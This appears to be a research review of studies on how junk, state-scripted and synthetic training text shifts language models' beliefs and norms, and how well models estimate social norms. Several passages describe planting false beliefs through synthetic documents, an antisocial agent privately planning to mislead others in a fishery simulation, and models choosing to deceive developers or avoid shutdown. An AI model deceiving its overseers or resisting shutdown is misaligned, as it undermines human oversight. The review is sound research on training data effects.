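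A model may recognise a content farm's style and still absorb its claims. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that a model can learn to discount a source. They trained a model on statements that linked made-up names to famous people, along with questions and answers about those people. Statements with one random tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with another tag never did. When the team then trained the model on new statements without questions, the model absorbed more from those with the reliable tag. The difference was small but grew with model size.

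Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that ordinary signs of credibility had almost no effect on how far a model adopted a false claim. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on synthetic documents that presented such a claim as true, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F. The model adopted the claim about as much whether the documents attributed it to well-known institutions, fictional ones or nobody. It adopted the claim more when the documents agreed with one another and stated it directly, which is easy for a content farm that writes a thousand articles from one template.

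The two results are compatible because only the first experiment's training data showed that a source was unreliable. One tag repeatedly appeared with wrong answers, whereas nothing in the synthetic documents indicated that the fictional institutions were unreliable. A model could therefore learn to discount content farms if other pages regularly contradicted them. This probably happens with baking temperatures and less with claims about what people secretly do or want, though only training experiments on such text can test this directly.

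### Moral categories before post-training

Post-training seems to modify what a model has already learned rather than replace it, at least for moral categories, so a distorted picture of people could still matter after post-training. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven pretrained models with the seven assistants built on them, looking for five categories from moral psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

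The team computed a direction for each category by averaging a model's internal activations over about 200 short scenarios and subtracting the average for contrasting scenarios. They then tested whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with that category scored higher along the direction than other posts. In the pretrained models, all 35 combinations of model and category showed some separation, from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. At the low end of that range, the two groups of posts overlap heavily.

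Post-training made some categories more distinct and others less distinct. For example, it strengthened care in one Llama model and weakened all five categories in a Qwen model of similar size. Pushing a model's activations along a category's direction consistently shifted its answers to a moral questionnaire in 68 of the 70 combinations of category and model (five categories, 14 models), so the directions affect what a model says.

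This makes it plausible that pretraining text influences an assistant's answers about right and wrong. But a model can distinguish loyalty from fairness and still misjudge how many people approve of reading a partner's messages. Yu and colleagues measured the model's moral categories, not its estimates of approval, and did not trace either to a particular kind of page.

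## Training experiments with engagement-driven and mass-produced text

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on Elsagate transcripts or content-farm articles and then measured the model's assumptions about what people do, approve of or want. The closest experiments used three other kinds of text, each of which resembles farmed content in one respect. Popular tweets won attention, news scripted by the Chinese government appeared in bulk on many sites, and invented reports about AI users gave a one-sided picture of what people want.

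All three experiments train an existing model further, because pretraining a new one for every mixture of text would cost too much. They compare the result with copies of the original model that had similar training on different text, since extra training can change a model's answers whatever the text contains.

### Short, popular tweets

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, tested whether junk from social media damages a model. They started with a million public Twitter posts and defined junk in two ways. Under the first, a junk tweet is shorter than 30 tokens and has more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total, while control tweets are longer than 100 tokens and have 500 or fewer such interactions. Under the second, clickbait, conspiracy theories, promotion and boastful lifestyle posts count as junk regardless of popularity.

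The collection held only 1.22 million tokens of long, unpopular tweets, so the team used about the same amount of junk. That amount equals more than 40,000 short tweets, or fewer than 12,200 long ones. They trained four small chat models for three passes on various mixtures of the two kinds of tweets. They then briefly trained each model on 5,000 instructions and answers so that it would still respond properly to questions.

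Popular tweets are usually written by one person, and farmed articles are much longer than 30 tokens, so the experiment tests the effect of training on text that wins attention but not on mass-produced text.

The clearest effect was on reasoning. When told to think step by step on school science questions, Llama 3 8B scored 74.9% after training on the control tweets and 57.2% after training on the junk. Much of the drop may come from a habit of answering briefly, which the model could plausibly have learned from forty thousand very short texts. After junk training, 84% of its wrong answers included no reasoning. The drop was smaller, from 47.8% to 41.6%, when the test didn't ask for reasoning.

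To test the models' norms, the team gave them harmful requests from two sets, AdvBench and HH-RLHF, and had GPT-4o grade how harmful each model's answers were. They also gave the models a personality questionnaire. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B under the first definition of junk. Scores are out of 100, and the first column is for the same model with no training on tweets.

| Measure | No tweets | Control only | 20% junk | 50% junk | 80% junk | Junk only |
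|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 77.2 | 74.9 | 73.4 | 68.2 | 67.2 | 57.2 |
| AdvBench risk | 61.4 | 77.6 | 91.6 | 80.2 | 88.6 | 88.8 |
| HH-RLHF risk | 57.2 | 62.8 | 63.6 | 45.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 33.5 | 30.0 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 18.9 | 22.8 | 29.9 | 21.8 | 47.0 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 73.0 | 68.5 | 71.4 | 67.9 | 64.3 |

Reasoning gets steadily worse as the share of junk rises, but the norm scores are erratic. AdvBench risk is highest at 20% junk. HH-RLHF risk is lowest at 50% junk, where the model gave safer answers than it did without any tweets. The control tweets raised AdvBench risk by 16.2 points, and replacing them with junk added only another 11.2. The control tweets also raised the psychopathy score from 2.2 to 33.5, although they were long, unpopular tweets with no obvious connection to psychopathy. Xing and colleagues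 note that earlier research found that even harmless extra training can weaken a chat model's safety training.

The team also tested length and popularity separately. AdvBench risk was 89.8 after training on short tweets and 61.2 after training on long ones, regardless of popularity. The gap was smaller for popularity, with a risk of 71.2 for tweets with more than 500 reactions and 64.8 for tweets with none. Popularity had the larger effect on reasoning, where it lowered scores by 16.6 points, compared with 10 for length. Brevity therefore seems to affect answers to harmful requests more than popularity does, which doesn't fit well with the idea that engagement itself distorts a model's norms.

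Even these differences may be partly noise. Two of the control groups consisted of tweets longer than 100 tokens and differed only in that one excluded popular tweets. The two sets probably overlapped heavily, yet AdvBench risk was 61.2 after training on one and 77.6 after training on the other. That 16.4-point gap is larger than the 11.2-point gap between junk and control in the main experiment.

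The other three models show how much the results depend on Llama. Each cell below gives two scores, the first after training on control tweets and the second after training on junk.

| Model | Step-by-step reasoning | AdvBench risk | HH-RLHF risk | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.9 → 57.2 | 77.6 → 88.8 | 62.8 → 70.8 | 33.5 → 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.4 → 83.5 | 45.6 → 44.4 | 55.2 → 61.8 | 0.2 → 1.1 |
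| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 37.3 → 31.4 | 71.0 → 88.0 | 64.0 → 70.0 | 9.7 → 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.7 → 86.4 | 40.8 → 46.4 | 51.8 → 53.8 | 1.8 → 2.1 |

HH-RLHF risk rose in all four models, which is the best evidence here that the junk text made answers more harmful. The psychopathy score increased by a large amount only in Llama. In the three Qwen models it rose by 0.3 to 2.5 points.

Xing and colleagues summarise the results for the four models with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group averages divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small groups. They count anything above 0.3 as non-trivial. AdvBench risk averages 66.9 after junk tweets and 58.8 after control tweets, with a standard deviation of about 22, so *g* is about 0.33 after correcting for groups of four. This is barely above the threshold, and four models are too few to say much about models in general.

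The second definition of junk is closer to farmed content, because many content farms publish clickbait and promotion. Junk of this kind also had weaker effects. Llama's reasoning score fell from 76.6% to 67.7% when all the tweets were junk, but didn't fall at all when 80% were. AdvBench risk barely changed, from 83.8 to 84.4, and agreeableness rose from 70.6 to 82.0. But HH-RLHF risk rose from 61.8 to 70.2, much as it had under the first definition. GPT-4o-mini sorted the tweets, and its labels matched those of three graduate students on 76% of the tweets they checked, so each group probably included some tweets that belonged in the other.

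None of these tests includes questions about what people do or approve of. A model could refuse fewer harmful requests and still correctly report that most people disapprove of them. The personality questionnaire measures how the model answers questions about itself. The experiment is therefore evidence that engagement-driven text can change a model's behaviour, but only indirect evidence about what the model has learned about people's behaviour and norms.

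### Scripted news from the Chinese state

Chinese newspapers, including commercial ones, print articles that the central government has scripted. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this material from newspapers into training data and then into models' answers. They used 530,694 scripted articles and another 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. They call both kinds of text state-coordinated media.

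They first looked for copies in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl. Their test compares runs of five words. If no run repeats within a document, the similarity of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by √(*ab*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of runs in each. Two documents match if their similarity is at least 0.2. For example, an article with 300 runs and a web page with 500 would match if they shared at least 78 runs, which is the number in a single copied passage of 82 words. The threshold is low because web pages contain a lot of text besides the article.

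About 3.1 million of the 189 million documents in the Chinese collection matched (1.64%), about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was higher among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, ranging from about 3% to 24%.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a blocklist of those sites would have left 88% of the matches in the corpus. Bulk text can spread far beyond the sites that first publish it. Some of the other sites may be content farms, which often fill their pages with copied news, but the study wasn't designed to count them.

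Commercial models had evidently trained on some of this text. Waight and colleagues gave them the first ten words of 20-word phrases that were typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from ordinary Chinese pages.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team gave extra training to copies of Llama 2 13B, a model with very little Chinese in its original data. Each copy trained on one of three collections:

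- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- ordinary Chinese web pages of similar length, with no close resemblance to state-coordinated media

The team saved each model after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000, and gave every saved version the same short training on instructions, mostly in English. They then asked each version 144 political questions about China, in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a Llama 2 that had skipped the Chinese training, and chose the answer more favourable to the Chinese government. If the Chinese training had no effect, GPT-4o should have chosen the new model's answer about half the time.

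After 6,400 scripted examples, it chose the new model's answer almost 80% of the time. The other two collections also made answers more favourable, but by less. The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is the most useful for farmed content, because both collections came from a controlled press and covered similar subjects. Something in the scripts other than their subject matter, perhaps their slant or repeated phrases, had an effect. However, the collections were matched only by category, and a category could be as broad as business and finance, so they may have covered different events.

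The win rate counts a slightly more favorable answer the same as a complete reversal, so a rate of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of the answers reversed. Some did, including answers to the question of whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the one trained on ordinary web pages answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the one trained on scripted news called China a democratic country. When GPT-4o rated each answer on its own, the scripted collection again had the largest effect.

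The team repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with similar results. The effect was strongest in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and less so to Korean. Answers about other countries changed much less.

A content farm may contradict itself from one page to the next, unlike a ministry that deliberately repeats its key phrases. A farm that posts "10 signs your partner is cheating" may also post "Why you should trust your partner" if both titles attract searches. The Llama result applies best to farms that make the same claim on thousands of pages, for example by filling in a template.

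The team also looked for signs of the same influence in commercial models. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, and translated the answers so that nine research assistants couldn't tell which language each answer came from. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, they chose the answer to the Chinese question 52.8% of the time, close to chance.

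A wider test covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. In countries with less press freedom, commercial models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English. This result fits the training experiment but can't show that state media caused the difference. Ordinary writers in these countries may also be more favourable to the government, or more careful about criticising it. Ordinary Chinese pages did shift Llama's answers a little.

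Campaigns without government backing can also get text into a training corpus. *Small edits, large models* (2026) examined animal welfare edits that an advocacy effort called PAW made to Wikipedia articles, many of them about companies. The study compared 36 of the edited sections with 36 other sections from the same articles, using a method that estimates which training documents most influence a model's answer. For 64 of 80 questions about animal welfare, the edited sections made up most of the five sections ranked most influential.

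That is not very surprising, since text about animal welfare should be more relevant to questions about animal welfare than the rest of a company's article. The study also trained two small models, one on 118 edited sections and one on 118 others, and measured how well each predicted both kinds of text. This tests whether a model learned the content, but not whether it came to give more weight to animal welfare. The edits are also quite unlike farmed content, because people wrote a small number of them for a site with many readers and careful editors.

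### Invented reports about AI users

The experiment closest to a test of learned norms is reported in *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026), which tested whether training a model on descriptions of what people want from AI changes how it treats people. The researchers took 1,625 situations from OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on how people use their products. A language model then wrote news articles, research papers, forum threads and other documents about these situations in four matching versions, which differ mainly in the motive they give to most users.

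For example, a researcher asks an AI system to review the literature in a field. In the prosocial version, the researcher wants to make the findings available to the public. In the self-advancing version, the researcher wants to build a career by legitimate means, and in the task version, only to finish the review. In the antisocial version, the researcher wants to leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders. Each version has about 12,400 training documents and 11 million words.

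Kumar and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3 32B on each version and then gave them requests with no stated history. The antisocial model inferred bad intent from 78% of benign requests, while every other model, including the original, did so for at most 2%. For requests that could serve either good or bad ends, the rate was 99% for the antisocial model and at most 23% for the others.

The antisocial model's responses also did not change with evidence about the individual user. When the researchers added five earlier requests from the same person, the other models were more suspicious after a record of exploitation than after a record of helping others. For ambiguous requests, the difference was 26 to 29 percentage points in the other models and zero in the antisocial model.

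The suspicious model was less helpful than the original with benign requests (0.79 against 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1) but more helpful with malicious ones (0.27 against 0.03). It may have started to treat exploitation as acceptable (an injunctive norm) because it learned that exploitation is common (a descriptive norm). The researchers did not test this explanation, and damage to the model's safety training could produce the same result.

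On questionnaires, the antisocial model also expressed less trust in people generally, not just AI users, and described the world as less good and less safe. In one game, each model had $10 and could send some of it to another player, who received triple the amount and could return part of it. After seeing ten exchanges in which a person had exploited others, the antisocial model sent that person $0.08 on average. It sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return, so its distrust was mainly of people.

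Other results are less consistent. When the models had no information about the other player, the antisocial model sent more money than the original did, despite its low trust scores. The team repeated the experiments on a second model, OLMo 3.1 32B, and most, but not all, of the main results held. For example, the antisocial OLMo model predicted a slightly larger return from a stranger than the prosocial one did ($13.2 against $12.6), though it sent much less ($1.1 against $3.4).

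The team also simulated a fishery, in which five AI agents share a lake that starts with 100 tons of fish. The fish left after each month's catch double, up to 100 tons, so the agents can fish indefinitely if each takes 10 tons a month. Groups of five original Qwen models lasted the full 12 months in all five runs. When an antisocial agent replaced one of the originals, none of 15 groups lasted that long, and in every run the replacement privately planned to mislead the others. With a prosocial replacement, 14 of 15 groups lasted the full 12 months.

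But a group made up entirely of prosocial models did worse than the original models, lasting the full year in only 6 of 15 runs. The extra training seems to have made the models worse at managing the lake, even when the documents praised human kindness. Kumar and colleagues report that this kind of training also caused some badly formatted answers, which a repair step reduced but didn't eliminate.

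The effect seems to come from the documents' claims about people's motives. In control experiments, models trained on stories of good and bad luck did not learn to suspect users, so a gloomy tone was not enough. A model trained on text about misbehaving AI endorsed the antisocial claims only 7.8% of the time. A new antisocial corpus that left out descriptions of the AI's behavior still produced nearly unanimous endorsement.

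The models also seem to have absorbed the claims, not just learned to repeat them. The team used simple statements about cities and translations to find a direction in the original model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. In each trained model, activations for the claims from its own documents were closer to the true side of that direction than activations for the competing claims. The models' estimates of users' motives also still differed after a message warned them that their training had included false information.

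The results from synthetic documents are good evidence that mass-produced descriptions of people can change what a model expects of people, which is one step in the argument about farmed text. They don't show whether a model would draw such a conclusion from farmed pages. The synthetic documents present the bad motive as an established finding or assume it, and they agree with one another. A content farm's article on the signs of a cheating partner may never say how many partners cheat. To be misled, a model would have to infer from the number of such articles that cheating is common, which is harder than learning a claim that thousands of documents state outright.

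### Dose, training stage and model size

Each experiment below used far less text than pretraining does, but engagement-driven or mass-produced text made up a far larger share of the training data than it does in pretraining. The text used in the largest run would be about 0.0007% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix.

| Study | Models | Extra training | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | Four, from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters | 1.22 million tokens, repeated three times | After post-training |
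| Waight and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | Up to 3.3 million tokens for the 80% result, and 33 million in all | Between pretraining and instruction training |
| Kumar and colleagues | Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B | 42.6 million tokens, including repeats | After post-training |

A small amount of text at the end of training can have a large effect, partly because later text tends to change a model more than earlier text does. Waight and colleagues call this an important complication, since they trained their Llama models on the scripted news last. In ordinary pretraining, a model continues to train on other text after it has trained on any particular farm's content.

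Pretraining could also make the effect larger, because it involves far more farmed text in total. If farmed pages made up 1% of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, they would supply about 59 billion tokens, roughly 1,400 times as many as the largest run in the table. These experiments can't show whether the greater quantity would outweigh the dilution.

Kumar and colleagues tested dilution by replacing most of their antisocial documents with ordinary web text while keeping the total amount of training the same. When antisocial documents made up 1% of the training text (about 426,000 tokens, equivalent to some 360 documents), the model endorsed the antisocial account of users 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone. The figure of 78% for benign requests comes from a model trained only on antisocial documents, so it doesn't show how a 1% share would affect a model's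 treatment of users.

The 1% result probably depends on the topic. Ordinary web text contains little about the motives of typical AI users, so the antisocial documents could dominate that subject even at 1% of the text. For dinner-table manners or infidelity, the other 99% would contain plenty of competing evidence.

One earlier study covers pretraining. Graf and colleagues, whose simulated web comments mostly failed to pass Olmo 3's filters, also trained models on data with planted propaganda. The propaganda affected pretrained models of every size they tested, whether or not it was written as a chat between a user and an assistant. After instruction training, the effect was smaller in larger models, but whether the effect survives post-training is a separate question. Propaganda written to change a model's answers is also a stronger test than text written to attract readers.

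Greater size doesn't reliably protect a model, although in the tweet experiment the junk raised AdvBench risk by 17 points in the smallest Qwen model and not at all in one with 14 times as many parameters.

In the Chinese and English comparison, however, the larger commercial models had the stronger slant. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, rated the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable to China in 84.0% of comparisons of its own answers and 72.6% of comparisons of answers from the older GPT-3.5. These models differ in more than size, so neither comparison isolates the effect of size.

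Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution will influence models most when it produces a large amount of one kind of text, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has little other training data and belongs mainly to one country. The Slovak farm in FineWeb2 meets the first and third conditions, but its pages were disconnected scraps with almost no repeated passages, so it might damage a model's Slovak without teaching the model anything specific about people. A few thousand English articles from one template, all making the same claim about cheating partners, meet the second condition, but English has far more competing text.

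The three-way design would also work for farmed content. Researchers could train one copy of a model on farmed articles about relationships, a second on articles by genuine authors on the same topics and of the same length, and a third on ordinary web pages. They could then compare each copy's answers with survey results on how common infidelity is, whether people approve of checking a partner's phone, and what people say they want from a relationship. The Llama 2 experiment ran on a single GPU, so this one would need little computing power. Collecting articles known to come from farms would be harder.

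## How accurately current models judge social norms

If farmed content had badly distorted the norms that language models learn, their answers about what people approve of should disagree with surveys of people. Three research teams compared models' answers with people's in 2025 and 2026. Models predicted Americans' judgments of everyday behaviour very well, but did worse at predicting differences between societies and how people react when someone breaks a norm. The newest models tested date from about spring 2026, so later ones may do better.

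### Everyday behaviour in the United States

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 555 scenarios that pair 37 behaviours with 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or fiddling with a phone at a family dinner. In a 2023 survey, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each model estimated the average rating for every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged the five estimates.

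They then measured how far each model's estimates were from the survey averages. They scored each participant the same way, treating their ratings as guesses at the average. The last column of the table repeats the comparison with the models' answers rounded to whole numbers, which is how participants had to answer.

| Model | Average error in points | Participants it beat | Participants it beat after rounding |
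|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the people, who gave their own opinions while the models predicted the average. Suppose five people rate singing on a bus 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. The average is 4, so a model that answers 4.5 is closer to it than four of them, though none of them is wrong about their own opinion. In a follow-up by the same group, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, 320 people estimated the norms instead of giving their own opinions, and six models still clearly outperformed the average person.

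The follow-up also found that different models make similar errors, so averaging their estimates helps little. People make larger errors, but these vary more from person to person and largely cancel out in an average. In the original study, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. All four models overestimated how acceptable it is to kiss at the cinema, by 1.5 to 3.0 points. Strimling and colleagues suggest this is because books and films often show romance in cinemas but rarely show annoyed neighbours. Farmed relationship advice could have a similar effect, but fiction seems a more obvious source. Three of the four models also badly underestimated how acceptable it is to read in church, perhaps because the participants had hymns and prayers in mind, in which case the error reflects a misreading of the question rather than a mistaken norm.

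These results are good evidence against a broad distortion of injunctive norms, at least American ones. They are much weaker evidence about narrow topics, because a few very bad estimates barely change an average over 555 scenarios. If GPT-4.5 had been wrong by 4 points on five scenarios about a topic common on content farms, and by its usual 0.68 on the other 550, its average error would have risen only to 0.71, still lower than that of every other model in the table. None of the scenarios covers infidelity or checking a partner's phone, and none covers how often people do something or whether they are glad they did.

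### Differences between societies

A model can correctly identify which behaviours people generally disapprove of and still misjudge where disapproval is strongest. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 scenarios, such as kissing in a public park or arguing at a party. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) then had four models estimate each society's average rating for each scenario, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

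The study measured the size of the differences between societies separately from their pattern. Suppose three societies rate a behaviour 0, 1 and 2. If a model estimates 0.8, 1 and 1.2, it gets the pattern exactly right but makes the differences a fifth of their real size. Estimates of 2, 1 and 0 would have the right size but reverse the pattern.

The models underestimated how much societies differ. For the average scenario, the standard deviation of their estimates across societies was between 43% and 49% of the survey's. They also predicted poorly which societies would give higher or lower ratings, with an average correlation across societies of only 0.23 to 0.33 between estimated and surveyed ratings. Within a single society, however, the correlation across scenarios was 0.83 to 0.87. This correlation can be high because societies agree on a great deal, so a model that gave the same 150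 ratings for every country would do well within each one without capturing any of the differences between them.

The survey is an imperfect benchmark because its samples were not nationally representative, and about 70% of the respondents in a typical society were students. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students and compared its answers with the students' ratings, the average correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.

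The general make-up of the corpus is a plausible cause of these errors. The models identified variation across societies best for behaviours that respondents often called vulgar. For GPT-5, the correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading the newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people discuss cultural differences in vulgar behaviour more openly. People probably write little about where it is acceptable to read a newspaper.

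The models did best on kissing and flirting, which doesn't fit well with the idea that farmed text is the main cause of their errors. Those topics probably attract far more clicks than newspapers do, so farmed text should do the most damage there. Content farms could still make societies look alike by publishing one etiquette article under 90 country names, but nobody has measured how much such text exists.

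Prompt language explains part of the shortfall. In 16 societies, prompting models in the language of the local survey restored between 22% and 69% of the missing variation, depending on the model. But the added variation was not always accurate. The surveys in Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference between the two countries when prompted in either Arabic or English.

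Post-training may also make societies look more alike in models' answers, although the best evidence concerns variation among people within a country. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) gave models short descriptions of real World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries and had them predict each person's answers to six questions. The pretrained Llama 3.1 70B produced answers with 1.22 times the spread of the real ones. After the first stage of post-training, on worked examples, this fell to 0.59 times, and later stages hardly restored it.

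Accuracy rose only 0.9 points in that first stage, to 51.2%. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have scored 52.6%. Some of the extra variety in the pretrained model's answers was error, since its wrong answers were further from the truth on average. But its overall distribution of answers was the closest to the human one of any model tested.

Further training on survey answers raised one model's accuracy to 57.9%, but its answers for Nigeria had only 11% of the variation found in real people's answers, compared with 70% to 87% for Western, industrialised countries. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have considered the training an improvement.

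### Reactions to broken norms

In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked what happens after someone breaks a norm, for example by taking credit for a coworker's work. They took 450 violations from a dataset of everyday situations, many from Reddit. For each violation, at least three of 871 American raters said how the violator and various observers would feel, and what the observers would and should do. The questions about what observers would do and should do correspond to descriptive and injunctive norms about enforcement, respectively. Six models answered the same questions.

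People expected observers of a norm violation to do nothing in 22% of cases when the observer was a close friend or relative, 38% when the observer was an acquaintance, and 60% when the observer was a stranger. The models predicted too much gossip and confrontation, and three open models overpredicted gossip among acquaintances by as much as 66%. When asked what observers *should* do, models tended to switch from gossip to telling the violator off, while people still preferred restraint. However, the larger commercial models did shift towards inaction when the observer was a stranger.

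The models' answers also varied less than people's. Rai and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is highest when every answer is equally common. With four possible answers, entropy is 2 bits if each has a probability of 25%, but about 0.24 bits if one has 97% and the others 1% each. All six models' ratings of how strongly people would feel had significantly lower entropy than the human ratings. Part of the gap is expected, because the human answers came from hundreds of people with different opinions, while each model is a single system that was not asked to imitate a group.

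Farmed text could help explain the harshness, since outrage draws attention. Twitter's engagement ranking selected angrier tweets than a chronological feed did. But reporting bias would have the same effect without any farms. A person who confronts a queue-jumper may post about it online, while the twenty people who said nothing have little reason to.

Rai and colleagues say the models' harshness may come from an excess of moral outrage in training text, post-training that rewards decisive answers, or safety rules that encourage condemnation. They tested only models that had already gone through post-training, so their results can't show how much each contributes. The human benchmark may also be too harsh, because people tend to overestimate how often others enforce norms. If so, the models are even further from what people actually do.

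The 90-society study shows some sign of the same harshness. On average, all four models rated behaviours as less acceptable than respondents did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points. They also exaggerated the differences between scenarios within a society, with a spread 1.33 to 1.58 times that of the survey. Training on text that mostly discusses clear-cut cases might cause this, as might training an assistant to give clear verdicts.

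Post-training is the better explanation for the lack of variety. Ziaei observed the drop in variety directly, and *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) also found that instruction-tuned models vary less than people do when they judge short descriptions of a person or situation.

### Comparisons that would separate the causes

An error that appears in an assistant but not in the pretrained model it was built on must come from post-training. The two are hard to compare, though, because a pretrained model continues text and may not answer a question at all. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* reports that pretrained models gave many more invalid answers than assistants did, and that their valid answers were less stable. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) notes that to treat both models alike, researchers have to give the assistant plain text without the markers that normally separate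 a user's message from the reply, which can misrepresent how the assistant behaves.

Researchers could get more reliable results by pretraining several models on corpora that differ in one kind of text, giving them all the same post-training, and comparing the finished assistants' answers with survey results.

| Comparison | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| A pretrained model and the assistant built on it | Only the assistant makes the error | Post-training |
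| A model trained without farmed pages and one trained without equally many ordinary pages on the same topics | The error shrinks only in the first | Farmed text |
| A model trained on extra first-hand accounts of daily life and one trained on extra text of other kinds | The error shrinks only in the first | Gaps in the general corpus |

The second row needs its control because removing farmed articles on infidelity also leaves less text on the subject overall, which alone could change the model's answers. The causes can also combine. For example, post-training could strengthen a bias the model already had.

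### What post-training leaves in place

Post-training doesn't seem to replace what a model learned in pretraining. The moral categories that Yu and colleagues traced are one example, and reward models, which many developers use in post-training, provide further evidence. A reward model scores possible answers, and the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that score well. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, but it starts out as a language model that has already been through pretraining.

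In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They compared the ranks of words about agency (achieving one's own goals, as in "freedom" and "success") with those of words about communion (relationships, as in "love" and "family").

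Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the models were prompted for the worst thing ever. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), which is usually considered a small to medium effect. Both families scored communion words highly. On average, the ten best-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama.

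The difference was already there in the underlying language models. To find the words on which two models disagreed most, the team used the score

½(*p* + *q*)(log *q* − log *p*)

where *p* is the probability that Gemma gives a token and *q* is the probability that Llama gives it. The first factor keeps junk out of the results. If *p* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.5, the score is 0.48. If *p* is one in a billion and *q* is one in a million, the ratio is much larger, but the score is almost zero because neither model would ever write the token.

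For "the greatest thing ever", "Freedom" scored highest among some 85,000 shared tokens and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma assistants of different sizes. Two small models showed the same split between agency and communion words before any post-training.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the small Llama and Gemma assistants, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed only during about the first third of training. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate it. That number may not carry over to other models or methods. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000 pairs. Another team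 had trained Llama and Gemma reward models on more than 630,000 pairs, using a method designed to preserve more of the original language model, and a striking gap remained between those too.

The experiment shows that preference data don't fully overwrite what a model had already learned. It can't show which pages led to Llama's preference for freedom, because the two model families differ in many ways besides their training text. Favoring the word "freedom" is also quite different from overestimating how many people cheat.

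### Documents added during pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on the same web data, varying only what it said about AI. One model was trained on the unfiltered data, and another on data from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on the unfiltered data plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two options, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding a shutdown.

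| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, scenarios related to the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. With an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model previously trained on text about well-behaved AI still chose the misaligned option less often than the unfiltered model (9% versus 34% of the time).

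The model trained on more text about badly behaved AI at first made more misaligned choices than the unfiltered model, but after post-training it made fewer. Tice and colleagues think the additional examples may have made the bad behaviour easier to correct, much as adding 4chan posts to the training data made toxicity easier to correct in experiments by Li and colleagues. The lasting effect of training text can therefore be the opposite of its initial effect.

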